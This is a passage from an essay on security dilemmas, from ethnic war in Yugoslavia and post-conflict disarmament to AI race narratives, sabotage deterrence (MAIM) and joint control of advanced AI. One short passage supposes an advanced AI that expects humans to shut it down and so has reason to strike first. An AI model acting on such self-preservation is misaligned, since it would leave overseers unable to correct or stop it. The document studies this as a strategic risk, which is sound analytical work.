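In the spring of 1990, Croatia's government reclassified its Serbs from a constituent nation to a minority, asked them for a loyalty oath and moved to replace Serb police with Croats. In August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on autonomy and defended it with armed roadblocks. By October, the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defense force. Posen thinks the Croats would probably have done better to arm before they seceded, but the Croats had reason to believe that the Serbs were about to arrest or kill Croat leaders.

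### Ukraine in the light of later war

Posen warned that peace between Russia and Ukraine might not last once the Soviet nuclear weapons on Ukrainian soil were gone. Without them, he wrote, Ukraine would have to rely on nationalism to motivate a weaker army, and Russian nationalists might become more assertive. He wanted the West to let Ukraine give up the weapons as slowly as the arms treaties allowed, and he doubted that security guarantees could replace them.

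In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine sent the last nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, backed a war in eastern Ukraine and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

The warning has held up better than the theory behind it. Posen thought Russia might attack out of fear for Russians stranded in Ukraine, but he had also noted that those in Crimea were a clear majority on defensible ground, and that nationalists wanted Crimea because it was a historic Russian conquest. Vladimir Putin's 2021 essay describing Russians and Ukrainians as one people also suggests a conflict of aims, although Mearsheimer and others blame Russian fear of NATO's expansion. Giving up its nuclear weapons made Ukraine easier to attack, but that does not explain why Russia waited eighteen years.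 It is also unclear how much the weapons would have deterred Russia, since Ukraine never had the codes to launch them. Posen was relying on Russia's fear that Ukrainians might seize them in a crisis.

### Fear, myths and predatory leaders

In *Spiraling to Ethnic War* (1996), Stuart Kaufman argued that anarchy leads to ethnic war only if there is also mass hostility and leaders willing to exploit it. His later work emphasizes myths that a group must rule a territory or perish. If two groups believe such a myth about the same land, neither can feel safe on terms the other could accept, so reassurance will achieve little until belief in the myths weakens.

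Paul Roe's *The Intrastate Security Dilemma* (1999) sorts cases by how far the parties' security needs really conflict. In a "tight" dilemma, both parties could be safe at once but misread each other. In a "regular" one, both want only safety, but what one needs to be safe makes the other unsafe. In a "loose" one, at least one party also wants power over the other. Roe later examined Transylvania, where Hungarians wanted separate schools to preserve their language and many Romanians saw this as a step toward secession. Riots there in March 1990 killed at least five people. Better information can resolve a tight dilemma like this one, but not a regular or loose one.

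Other scholars explain the violence in Yugoslavia less by fear and more by predation. V. P. Gagnon argued in 1994 that Serbia's leaders provoked ethnic conflict to protect themselves from reformers at home. John Mueller's *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000) attributes much of the violence to small gangs of criminals and football hooligans, whom a competent police force might have stopped.

Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast's *The Rationality of Fear* (1999) offers a reason why so many ordinary people went along with such leaders. It argues that people may rationally support a leader they distrust if the danger is terrible enough, just as a government may arm against a loss that is unlikely but permanent. The leader only has to make the danger plausible, and can do so by provoking the other side. The critics are probably right about who did most to start the war in Croatia, but their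 explanation still depends on the fear that Posen described.

Statistics on when civil wars begin partly support Posen. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and David Laitin studied countries year by year from 1945 to 1999, a period with 127 civil wars. The odds of a war beginning were about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence, as Posen's account of new anarchy would suggest. But once they allowed for income, ethnically diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. Poverty and weak government mattered more. Their data also cannot show whether rebels acted out of fear or opportunism.

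### Walter on disarming after a civil war

Fear also makes civil wars hard to end. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, compared several possible causes of successful settlement across 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. She counted a settlement as successful if a negotiated agreement ended the war for at least five years. Outside guarantees of the parties' safety were by far the best predictor of success. Of the 35 wars without such a guarantee, 33 ended in a decisive victory.

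Many of those wars never had serious talks, so the 17 that did are a fairer comparison.

| Wars with serious talks | Settled | Ended in victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |

If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six cases with guarantees would be among the eight settlements would be about 0.2 percent. Skilled mediators, ethnic differences and how easily the parties could divide the country had little or no clear effect. A military stalemate helped, though less than a guarantee.

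Walter's explanation is a commitment problem. Two states that make peace can keep their armies, but parties to a civil war have to merge theirs, and neither can enforce the bargain once it has disarmed. Disarming gradually doesn't solve this. Suppose each side has 10,000 fighters and needs 3,000 to survive a surprise attack. Both can safely cut 1,000 at a time until they reach 3,000, but neither will want to make the next cut, because the other could attack after it. Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970 settled their civil wars without guarantees, but in both wars the parties had no organized armies to disband.

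To check whether guarantors were choosing the easy cases, Walter looked at agreements that had settled the main political issues and still failed. Uganda's rivals agreed in 1985 to share power and form a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad, a unity government took office in November 1979, but the promised African force did not arrive on time, and the government broke down by the following March.

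Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement, which Syrian troops enforced, among the six successes, but this is doubtful because most historians date that war from 1975 to 1990. If it is counted as a failure, five of the six settlements with guarantees succeeded, compared with two of the eleven without. Her book *Committing to Peace* (2002) extends the study to 1992 and finds that 62 percent of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but that the parties failed to implement almost half of them.

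Walter argues that a guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and a visible commitment, such as troops on the ground. It does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians seem to have felt safer in 1979 because they thought Britain favored them. About 2,500 UN troops backed Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement, but Belgium withdrew its contingent after ten of its soldiers died at the start of the genocide, and most of the force soon left.

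### When members hand over their weapons

Members of a world authority that gave up their most destructive weapons would face the problem Walter describes, but they could not use her solution of an outside guarantor, because no power would remain outside the authority. Suppose two members declare 500 warheads each, and one hides another 20. The hidden warheads hardly matter while both members still have hundreds, but once both have handed over everything they declared, the member that cheated can threaten a rival that has none.

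The members could guarantee one another's security, but Russia made security promises to Ukraine and later attacked it. The authority could be the guarantor if it already had enough force, but then members would have to trust whoever controlled that force.

Some of Walter's cases suggest partial substitutes for a strong guarantee. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee of the six, little more than the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise, but it split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. In Zimbabwe, many of the assembly points were close to a border, so the rebels could escape if the other side attacked. Walter also found that former enemies felt safer when each kept some weapons that the other could see.

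Members of a world authority could similarly keep small nuclear forces able to survive a surprise attack while the authority took control of inspection and the largest AI training runs. The authority could not easily compel a nuclear-armed member to obey, which is a serious weakness if that member is hiding a dangerous laboratory. But states would be more likely to join, and a broken promise would not leave them helpless.

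### When members dispute control

A dispute over who runs the authority could be as dangerous as the original transfer. Members might disagree about an election, or one might conclude that its rivals had taken over the command. Robert Mugabe, a leader of the Zimbabwean rebels, told an interviewer in 1977 that he would rather have the army and let his opponents have every seat in parliament than the reverse. Governments in a divided world authority would probably feel the same about its strike force.

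Posen noted that arms depots become tempting targets when a state collapses, because captured weapons immediately add to the captor's strength. A world authority's arsenal would be a much larger prize. If a single headquarters controlled the whole arsenal, a faction that seized it would gain a monopoly, so each faction would have a reason to seize it first. Dividing the arsenal among several members would reduce that temptation, but it would also give each member the beginnings of a private army.

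The Soviet and Yugoslav breakups of 1991 suggest that the loyalty of the forces matters as well as the location of the weapons. Soviet long-range nuclear weapons were in four republics, yet the chain of command held and nobody fought over them. The Yugoslav army had officers from every republic, but during the breakup it increasingly served Serbia's leaders. A warning sign for a world authority would be officers starting to take orders from their home governments. If AI systems ran much of the force, members would also need to watch who could change the systems' instructions.

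### If the authority fails after disarmament

If a central authority collapsed after everyone had disarmed, countries could race to rearm, since they would still know how to build the weapons. Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that general disarmament would therefore not remove the incentive to act first. Suppose one country could build a nuclear weapon in six months and its rival in nine. If neither had any at the start, the faster one would have a three-month monopoly. That lead would matter very little if each had kept 50 warheads that could survive an attack.

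If the central authority broke down, some members would also inherit more than others. The country that hosted the authority's monitoring system might get records of everyone's laboratories and defenses, and the country that hosted its computers might keep its best AI models. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how to divide or destroy these assets, and by ensuring that they would all need about the same time to rearm. They could also keep purely protective equipment, such as masks and vaccine stocks, under national control from the start.

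Disarmament can still be worthwhile despite this danger. Suppose the risk of nuclear war without a central authority is 0.5 percent a year, or about 39 percent over a century. An authority would remove this risk while it lasted, but it has a 25 percent chance of failing during the century, and half of all failures would lead to nuclear war. The chance of war over the century would then be about 12.5 percent, and the countries would probably fight with far fewer weapons. If the authority had a 90 percent chance of failing, though, the chance of war would be 45 percent, which is higher than with no authority. Members that expect the authority to be fragile should therefore give it less of their power to defend themselves.

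### Settlement beyond Earth

An authority that governed all of Earth might still lose its monopoly if people settled elsewhere. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that if humanity spread over many worlds, it would probably live in anarchy and be highly prone to total war. According to Fenwick's 2022 summary, Deudney thinks the geography of space would make it impossible to unify the colonies under one government and would leave Earth exposed. Colonists might in time evolve into separate species with little sympathy for people on Earth, and any who were able to redirect asteroids could use them as weapons.

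Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, calls the result of space settlement a "solar archipelago," like Earth before regular contact joined its continents. A world government would then have outside enemies for the first time, and might become tyrannical to resist them. According to Crawford's 2022 review of *Dark Skies*, Deudney wants people to delay settlement for at least several centuries.

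Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that colonies could belong to a federation from their founding, as new American states did. He argues that distance would not prevent this, because a message reaches Pluto in about five hours, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787. But a federation must also be able to enforce its orders. In 1787 troops could travel almost as fast as a letter, whereas a spacecraft takes six months or more to reach Mars. A federation could send orders to a rebellious colony on Mars within half an hour, but it could not enforce them for most of a year unless it already had forces there.

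The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* objects that asteroids make poor weapons. Making one hit Earth is much harder than making it miss, and astronomers who track large asteroids could probably notice the change of course in time for the asteroid to be deflected. The article adds that nuclear weapons are smaller, more accurate and easier to hide. These points weaken Deudney's most dramatic example, but a colony with nuclear weapons could still threaten Earth.

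Some historical evidence suggests a milder outcome. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of Deudney's book, counts only about 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies in four centuries. But these colonies shared a language and many institutions with Britain, whereas Deudney expects settlers in space to grow steadily less like the people they left.

Distance would also give both sides time to see an attack coming. Deudney himself, in *Bounding Power*, gave this as the reason separate states could once survive in anarchy. But people in a sealed habitat depend on its walls and air supply, so even a small attack could kill them all. Colonies might deter one another if they could hide some of their weapons in deep space. Otherwise, they would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis.

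## Testing whether the dilemma is inevitable

Posen argues that ethnic groups fear one another because no authority stands above them, and Deudney argues the same about space colonists. If anarchy alone causes this fear, only ending anarchy, and not better design, could keep a project to secure humanity from setting off a security dilemma. Critics reply that people learn this fear and can sometimes unlearn it.

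### Why anarchy might be enough

Waltz gave two accounts of what anarchy does. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), anarchy allows wars to happen because nothing prevents them, but something else, such as an ambitious ruler, has to start them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), anarchy itself leads states to compete, even if no ruler is ambitious. States have nobody to protect them, so they must look after themselves. Those that fail to do so lose out, and the others learn from their example.

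Mearsheimer builds the stronger version from five assumptions: states live in anarchy, can hurt one another, can't be certain of one another's intentions, want to survive, and are rational. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he uses this reasoning against Western leaders who hoped to base Europe's security on international institutions after the Cold War. He concludes that no amount of cooperation could eliminate the competition for security.

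In *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt (1995) accepts all five assumptions but rejects the conclusion. He argues that an attack can be possible without being likely, and that its likelihood depends on what states have done to one another before.

### A first encounter between strangers

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, imagines two parties that have never met. Each wants to survive and has some weapons, but neither wants conquest. One makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating, waving its weapons or laying them down. The other guesses what the gesture means, partly by considering what it would have meant by the same gesture, and responds. After many rounds, each has settled expectations about the other and about its own role.

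His example is a visit by aliens. If they arrive with a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, people will treat them as enemies. If one ship arrives with what seems to be a message of peace, people will be highly alert but will probably try to reassure the visitors. Neither case involves a galactic government, so the lack of one can't explain why people respond differently.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Wendt points out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he describes three "cultures of anarchy."

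| Culture | How states see one another | What they expect | When Wendt thinks it prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemies | Violence without limits | Until the seventeenth century |
| Lockean | Rivals | Some violence, but no attempt to eliminate one another | Since 1648 |
| Kantian | Friends | No force in disputes, and joint defense against threats | Recently, among democracies |

Wendt accepts that a single expansionist state can force all the others to arm. How much damage it does depends on when it appears. States that already distrust one another will struggle to unite against it, while states that already regard an attack on one as an attack on all may defeat it and stay friends.

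Wendt's argument is weakest in its treatment of risk. He says nobody can be certain of walking to class safely, yet people don't live in constant fear. But people walk to class in towns with police, so the example partly supports the realists. Real first encounters can also go very badly. The Aztec ruler Moctezuma let Hernán Cortés into his capital in November 1519, and by August 1521 the Spanish and their local allies had destroyed it. When a mistake could be fatal, even a small chance of hostility may justify arming.

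E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* raises a different problem. Wendt's strangers are not really free of preconceptions, because anyone who can recognize a threat or a peace offering already has ideas about other people. Wendt deliberately leaves domestic politics out of the example, and concedes that it may shape states' aims more than their dealings with one another do.

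### When war becomes unthinkable

Karl Deutsch and his colleagues used the term "security community" in 1957 for a group whose members are confident of settling their disputes without war. Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998). In their account, states first get a reason to cooperate, such as a common enemy or a new technology. Trade, meetings and shared institutions then give officials practice in dealing with one another. Trust and a sense of belonging together come later. In a mature community, members may keep large armies but no longer prepare to use them against one another.

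Two countries can be at peace for a long time without forming a security community. In 1930, American officers completed a plan for war with the British Empire that included invading Canada, even though the United States and Canada had been at peace for more than a century. Since the late 1950s, the two countries have run their air defenses through a joint command, which neither could easily do while preparing to fight the other.

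### Attachment to a rivalry

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, argues that states can get stuck in hostility because they need "ontological security," a stable sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. They get this sense from routines with other states, and hostile routines can provide it just as friendly ones can.

Two security seekers may arm because neither is sure of the other's motives. After many rounds, they still don't know those motives, but each knows very well how the other will behave, and officials can plan around that. In time, each state comes to see itself as the other's rival, and peace would leave it unsure how to act. Mitzen calls such states competitors. Unlike expansionists, they don't want anything in particular from each other, but they are no longer security seekers either, because they wouldn't end the rivalry even if they could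 do so safely.

If Mitzen is right, the kind of reassurance Kydd describes may fail in an old rivalry, because neither side can take in evidence that the other has changed. Mitzen thinks this helps explain why the Oslo peace process between Israelis and Palestinians failed, since it relied on small steps to build confidence. Truth commissions and joint panels of historians might help more by getting both sides to examine their habits.

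Mitzen uses these cases as illustrations and says that testing must come later. Testing will be difficult. Gellwitzki, in *The positions of ontological insecurity in international relations*, asks how anyone could determine whether a state is ontologically secure, and Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, write that the research seems to have reached an impasse. Ordinary fear, or arms companies protecting their sales, could also keep a rivalry going. The best evidence for attachment to the rivalry would be two governments both refusing a safe way out that required little sacrifice.

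### Who decides what a threat is

Booth and Wheeler's *The Security Dilemma* (2008) divides the problem into two choices. A government must first decide whether a neighbor's new weapons are for defense or attack (the dilemma of interpretation), and then whether to be firm or conciliatory (the dilemma of response). Booth and Wheeler accuse Mearsheimer of eliminating both choices. As E-International Relations' *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?* explains, a government that must always assume the worst has nothing to interpret and only one possible response.

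Booth and Wheeler accept that uncertainty is permanent, but think people can transcend the dilemma by building trust that lasts despite the uncertainty. Spouses and business partners build this kind of trust without being certain about each other. But a betrayed spouse can usually leave, while a government that misjudges a much stronger rival may not be able to recover.

Other critical scholars ask who does the interpreting, and for whom. Booth argued in *Security and Emancipation* (1991) that states should be a means to people's security, and J. Ann Tickner's *Gender in International Relations* (1992) pointed out that policies meant to protect the state can make many of its people, especially women, less safe. A general and a refugee might therefore strongly disagree about whether a country is secure.

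Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitization" in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat. Someone with authority declares that the issue endangers the existence of something valuable. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. For example, officials who treat the sale of AI chips as a trade matter will ask about prices and jobs, but if they treat it as a matter of national survival, they may ban the sale and classify their reasons.

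Securitization theory explains how a claim gains political force, but not whether the claim is true. An engineered pathogen would kill people whether or not a minister had called it a security threat, and a government that refused to use emergency measures might respond too late. The theory is more useful as a warning to people trying to secure humanity. "Humanity is in danger" is about the strongest security claim anyone can make, and the people making it might be a few officials and company executives whom most of humanity never chose.

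### The realist replies

Copeland (2005), in *Constructivism and International Relations*, argues that even states on very good terms remain unsure about each other's future leaders, because a state can change from within whatever its neighbors do. Copeland uses this point against Wendt, arguing that the more easily states can change, the less others can learn about a friendly government's successor from its behavior.

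Recent events support Copeland. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to gain Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an American ally since 1949. Few Danish officials would have planned for that ten years earlier.

Mearsheimer's other reply is that if ideas can transform world politics, there should be many periods in which they did, yet states have competed for power for centuries. Wendt thinks this confuses a description with an explanation, because wars are evidence that states compete, but not that anarchy makes them do it. He adds that most states today follow most international law most of the time. Wendt's distinction is sound, but people who want to rely on a transformation still need examples of one.

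### The end of the Cold War

Wendt describes Gorbachev's policy as a deliberate attempt to change a hostile relationship. Soviet leaders first lost confidence in the Leninist belief that capitalist and socialist states were bound to clash. They then considered how their own conduct had kept the conflict going. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan, made unequal arms cuts and treated the West as a partner, hoping it would start to behave like one. The policy could succeed only if the West responded in kind. Mitzen notes that American officials at first thought his concessions were tricks, and the conflict would have continued if that view had prevailed.

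Mearsheimer thinks the West relaxed because Soviet power collapsed, but Margaret Thatcher said the Cold War was over in November 1988, when the Soviet Union still controlled Eastern Europe and had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the West. It survived for three more years. Western leaders were responding at least partly to what Gorbachev did.

Wendt's explanation also depends on Soviet weakness, because it begins with the Soviet economy failing to keep up with the West. A richer Soviet Union might never have reconsidered its beliefs. The new relationship also didn't last. Russia later fought wars against Ukraine, the kind of outcome a cautious government would fear if it accepted Copeland's argument, even if Western policy contributed to them.

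### Western Europe since 1945

France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In the early 1950s, they and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly to make another war impossible. Wendt suggests that such cooperation may have changed what these states wanted between 1950 and 1990.

Realists have other explanations for the peace. The Soviet threat gave Western Europeans a reason to stay together, and American troops protected them from one another as well as from Moscow. But Ruggie (1995) points out that American leaders promoted NATO and European unification, often against the advice of realists. American power protected the new institutions, but it doesn't explain why American leaders wanted them.

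German reunification in 1990 was a useful test, because it made Germany larger just as the Soviet threat was fading. Thatcher and the French president, François Mitterrand, were privately alarmed. As Copeland would expect, forty years of cooperation had not removed their doubts about what Germany might become. But their fear did not produce a spiral. France responded by seeking a common currency with Germany, and neither France nor Britain began an arms race against it.

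This is strong evidence against the claim that anarchy always makes states compete for security. It is much weaker evidence that other states could do the same, since American troops stayed in Europe and the process took decades. Winning China's trust within five years, with no outside protector, would be harder.

### Whether talk of an AI race can create one

The American "missile gap" shows how a false belief about a rival can feed an arms race. In the late 1950s, politicians and air force officials warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviets had very few. The Kennedy administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force later in the decade. The American lead was one reason for the Soviet buildup, though there were others, including the Soviets' humiliation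 over Cuba.

Suppose each of two governments would start a crash AI program if it thought the other was more than 40 percent likely to have one. Each puts the chance at 25 percent, so neither starts. Speeches and lobbying then raise one government's estimate to 50 percent without any new evidence, and it starts a program. The other government notices and starts one too, so the false claim that it had a program becomes true. If the first government's original estimate had been 5 percent, the same campaign might not have raised it above 40 percent.

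Rendall and colleagues think something similar could happen with AI. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is publicly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold.

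Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) examines the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that this account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can gain subsidies and lighter regulation if the account is accepted. Some of the people promoting it probably believe it.

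The evidence about China is less reassuring than it looks. Public speeches reveal little about any secret program. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, which shows an ambition to compete, though not necessarily to build superintelligence first. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence too.

Talk of a race also doesn't determine policy. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do that. So far, such talk seems to have made a race easier to justify, but not inevitable.

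A project to secure humanity could avoid adding to the problem by describing dangerous capabilities instead of dangerous countries, and by publishing corrections when it has overestimated a rival. Anyone whose budget depended on the original estimate would dislike these corrections. They would be most useful early, before the rivals settled into the routines Mitzen describes.

### Whether a shared danger can create a shared identity

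At their first summit, in 1985, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would help each other if aliens attacked, and Gorbachev said they would. Some people hope pandemics or uncontrolled AI could unite rivals in the same way.

History suggests that a common danger can produce cooperation without much trust. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union defeated Nazi Germany together and were rivals again within about two years. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

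Adler and Barnett's account offers a more realistic hope, because a common threat only begins the process and repeated cooperation has to complete it. Rendall and colleagues recommend collaborative research on AI safety, which could succeed even if more ambitious agreements failed. Engineers who spent years checking one another's systems might come to trust one another, though their governments could still overrule them.

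An identity based on opposition to an outsider creates a further problem if the outsider is an AI system. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between humans and advanced AI. People fear that the system will gain an advantage over them, and the system expects them to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

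## Applying the tests to four plans for securing humanity

People who worry about dangerous AI have proposed different ways to secure humanity against it. Some want one coalition to gain a lead large enough to police everyone else. A second group wants rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and a third wants governments to control the most powerful AI jointly. A fourth would build defenses without policing anyone.

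### A lead large enough to police the world

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the early case for a decisive lead. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development in a project like the Manhattan Project, with close allies as partners. The coalition would reach superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to make its systems safe. Once China could see it would lose, the coalition would offer it a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the coalition would stay out of China's affairs and share AI's peaceful benefits.

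The weak point of this offer is its timing, because China would have to trust a promise that the coalition no longer needed to keep. This is an extreme commitment problem. If Chinese leaders foresaw it, they would have a reason to act earlier.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, it kept its progress secret, or its rivals thought they could still win. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so the country would have no reason to hurry. Secrecy would be hard to keep, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. And if rivals thought they could still win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Protecting the coalition's models from theft would stop rivals from keeping up by spying, but it would also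 give them more reason to attack.

This list omits a rival that understands the danger but holds back because an attack would probably fail. American officials had similar doubts about attacking the Soviet Union in the early atomic years. A race therefore may not lead to war, even though it creates a strong motive for it.

The coalition would also have to use its lead to police other states. The essayist Gwern asks what a country with a one-year lead would do with it. It could hack China's AI programs, seek approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share its technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Only the hacking and the air strikes would stop a dangerous project, and both are attacks on a nuclear power. Fearon, Kreps and colleagues think a lead in AI would not overcome a nuclear deterrent. If so, the coalition could police weak states but not its main rival.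 A coalition whose lead did overcome the deterrent would threaten that rival's survival.

Citizens of the leading country would also have reason to be afraid. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over them as over foreigners, and a fast, secret project would give legislators little chance to prevent this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that no great power would let a rival get that far. They expect governments to disable threatening AI projects, by methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also propose keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous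 users, and keeping the United States competitive.

Full recursive self-improvement, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion," would be the clearest trigger for sabotage. It might give one country an overwhelming lead, or its developers might lose control of the result, and either outcome would threaten everyone else.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this plan's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is to try to bring about this standoff so that both countries advance slowly and safely together. A critic can accept that sabotage is likely and still think it unwise to encourage it.

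#### Whether the threat is credible

A threat of sabotage deters only if the other side expects the sabotage to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually cause only a delay. If someone corrupts a model, its developers can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two series of war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

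Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could overtly attack hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had argued earlier, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a country loses about as much by stopping its program voluntarily as it would if someone else destroyed the program, so it might as well continue.

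Suppose success would be worth 100 to a racing country and the project costs 10. If sabotage can only make the project fail, the country keeps racing unless it thinks sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If the saboteur also threatens wider attacks that would do another 50 in damage whether or not the project survived, the country stops racing once it thinks sabotage is more than 40 percent likely to succeed. The wider threat deters better, but it is more likely to lead to war.

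Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI development is currently easy to disrupt. The largest data centers are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined racer, because protecting a project takes resources away from research. A rival that hardened its sites and refused to negotiate would also reveal its belligerence.

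This last argument repeats the mistake Butterfield described. A government that merely feared sabotage would also harden its sites and might refuse talks that exposed them.

#### Thresholds and intelligence

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. But AI research becomes automated gradually, so a company can hand over a little more of the work each month without crossing an obvious line. Its models can also gain new abilities after training ends.

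AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the further difficulty that governments cannot see one another's progress well. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Spies would detect 90 percent of real recursions, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there was none. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is

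0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32 percent.

About two out of three attacks on this evidence would hit a country that had not crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Governments could also clarify their thresholds in regular talks, and mild early sabotage would serve as a warning. A recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

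The comparison with cyberattacks is weak, because a government knows when its power grid has failed. Inspection is a better answer. If inspectors reduced the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, about 83 percent of alarms would be correct. But MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because governments need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and they need a credible threat to obtain inspections. A government could avoid this problem by punishing any refusal to admit inspectors, but it might then attack a rival that had done nothing dangerous.

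#### Keeping data centers vulnerable

Sabotage deters only while each side's AI projects remain vulnerable to attack, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect them in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM requires each side to be able to disable the other's AI at any time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant MAIM to meet the conditions of nuclear deterrence. It works by disruption instead of retaliation, and it only has to hold for some years, until governments can build something more stable. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create.

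They are right that governments might sabotage each other without any doctrine. But MAIM requires governments to keep the ability to attack permanently, and it makes a country that is about to secure its AI against sabotage look like an aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercive act is the bid for dominance. In a real crisis, each government would probably accuse the other of coercion.

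### Joint control with enforcement

Proposals for joint control range from limiting AI development by treaty to building a single shared laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else.

Katzke and Futerman favor a narrower treaty that covers only superintelligence. They agree with Vaynman and Volpe that AI in general is a poor subject for arms control. They think superintelligence would be easier to inspect, because it would need unusually large data centers and nobody's economy depends on it yet. They admit that control would be harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with far less computing.

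Their argument works well for finding the largest data centers but less well for finding out what happens inside them, because companies use the same chips to develop commercial models, and an ordinary model may reach the forbidden level without a separate project. MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at the point where firms make the most advanced chips or gather them in large numbers. Inspectors could much more easily see when firms cross that line, but the world would wait longer for the medicines and other benefits of advanced AI.

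A treaty also needs a way to deal with a country that breaks it or never joins. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely have to go that far, because each government would know that cheating would restart a race it did not want. If they are wrong, joint control becomes more like MAIM among its members and a policing coalition toward outsiders.

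### Defenses without policing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as clean indoor air, secure software, sturdy local infrastructure and better ways to check information. Many different groups would build and share them, so no central authority would have to decide whom to trust.

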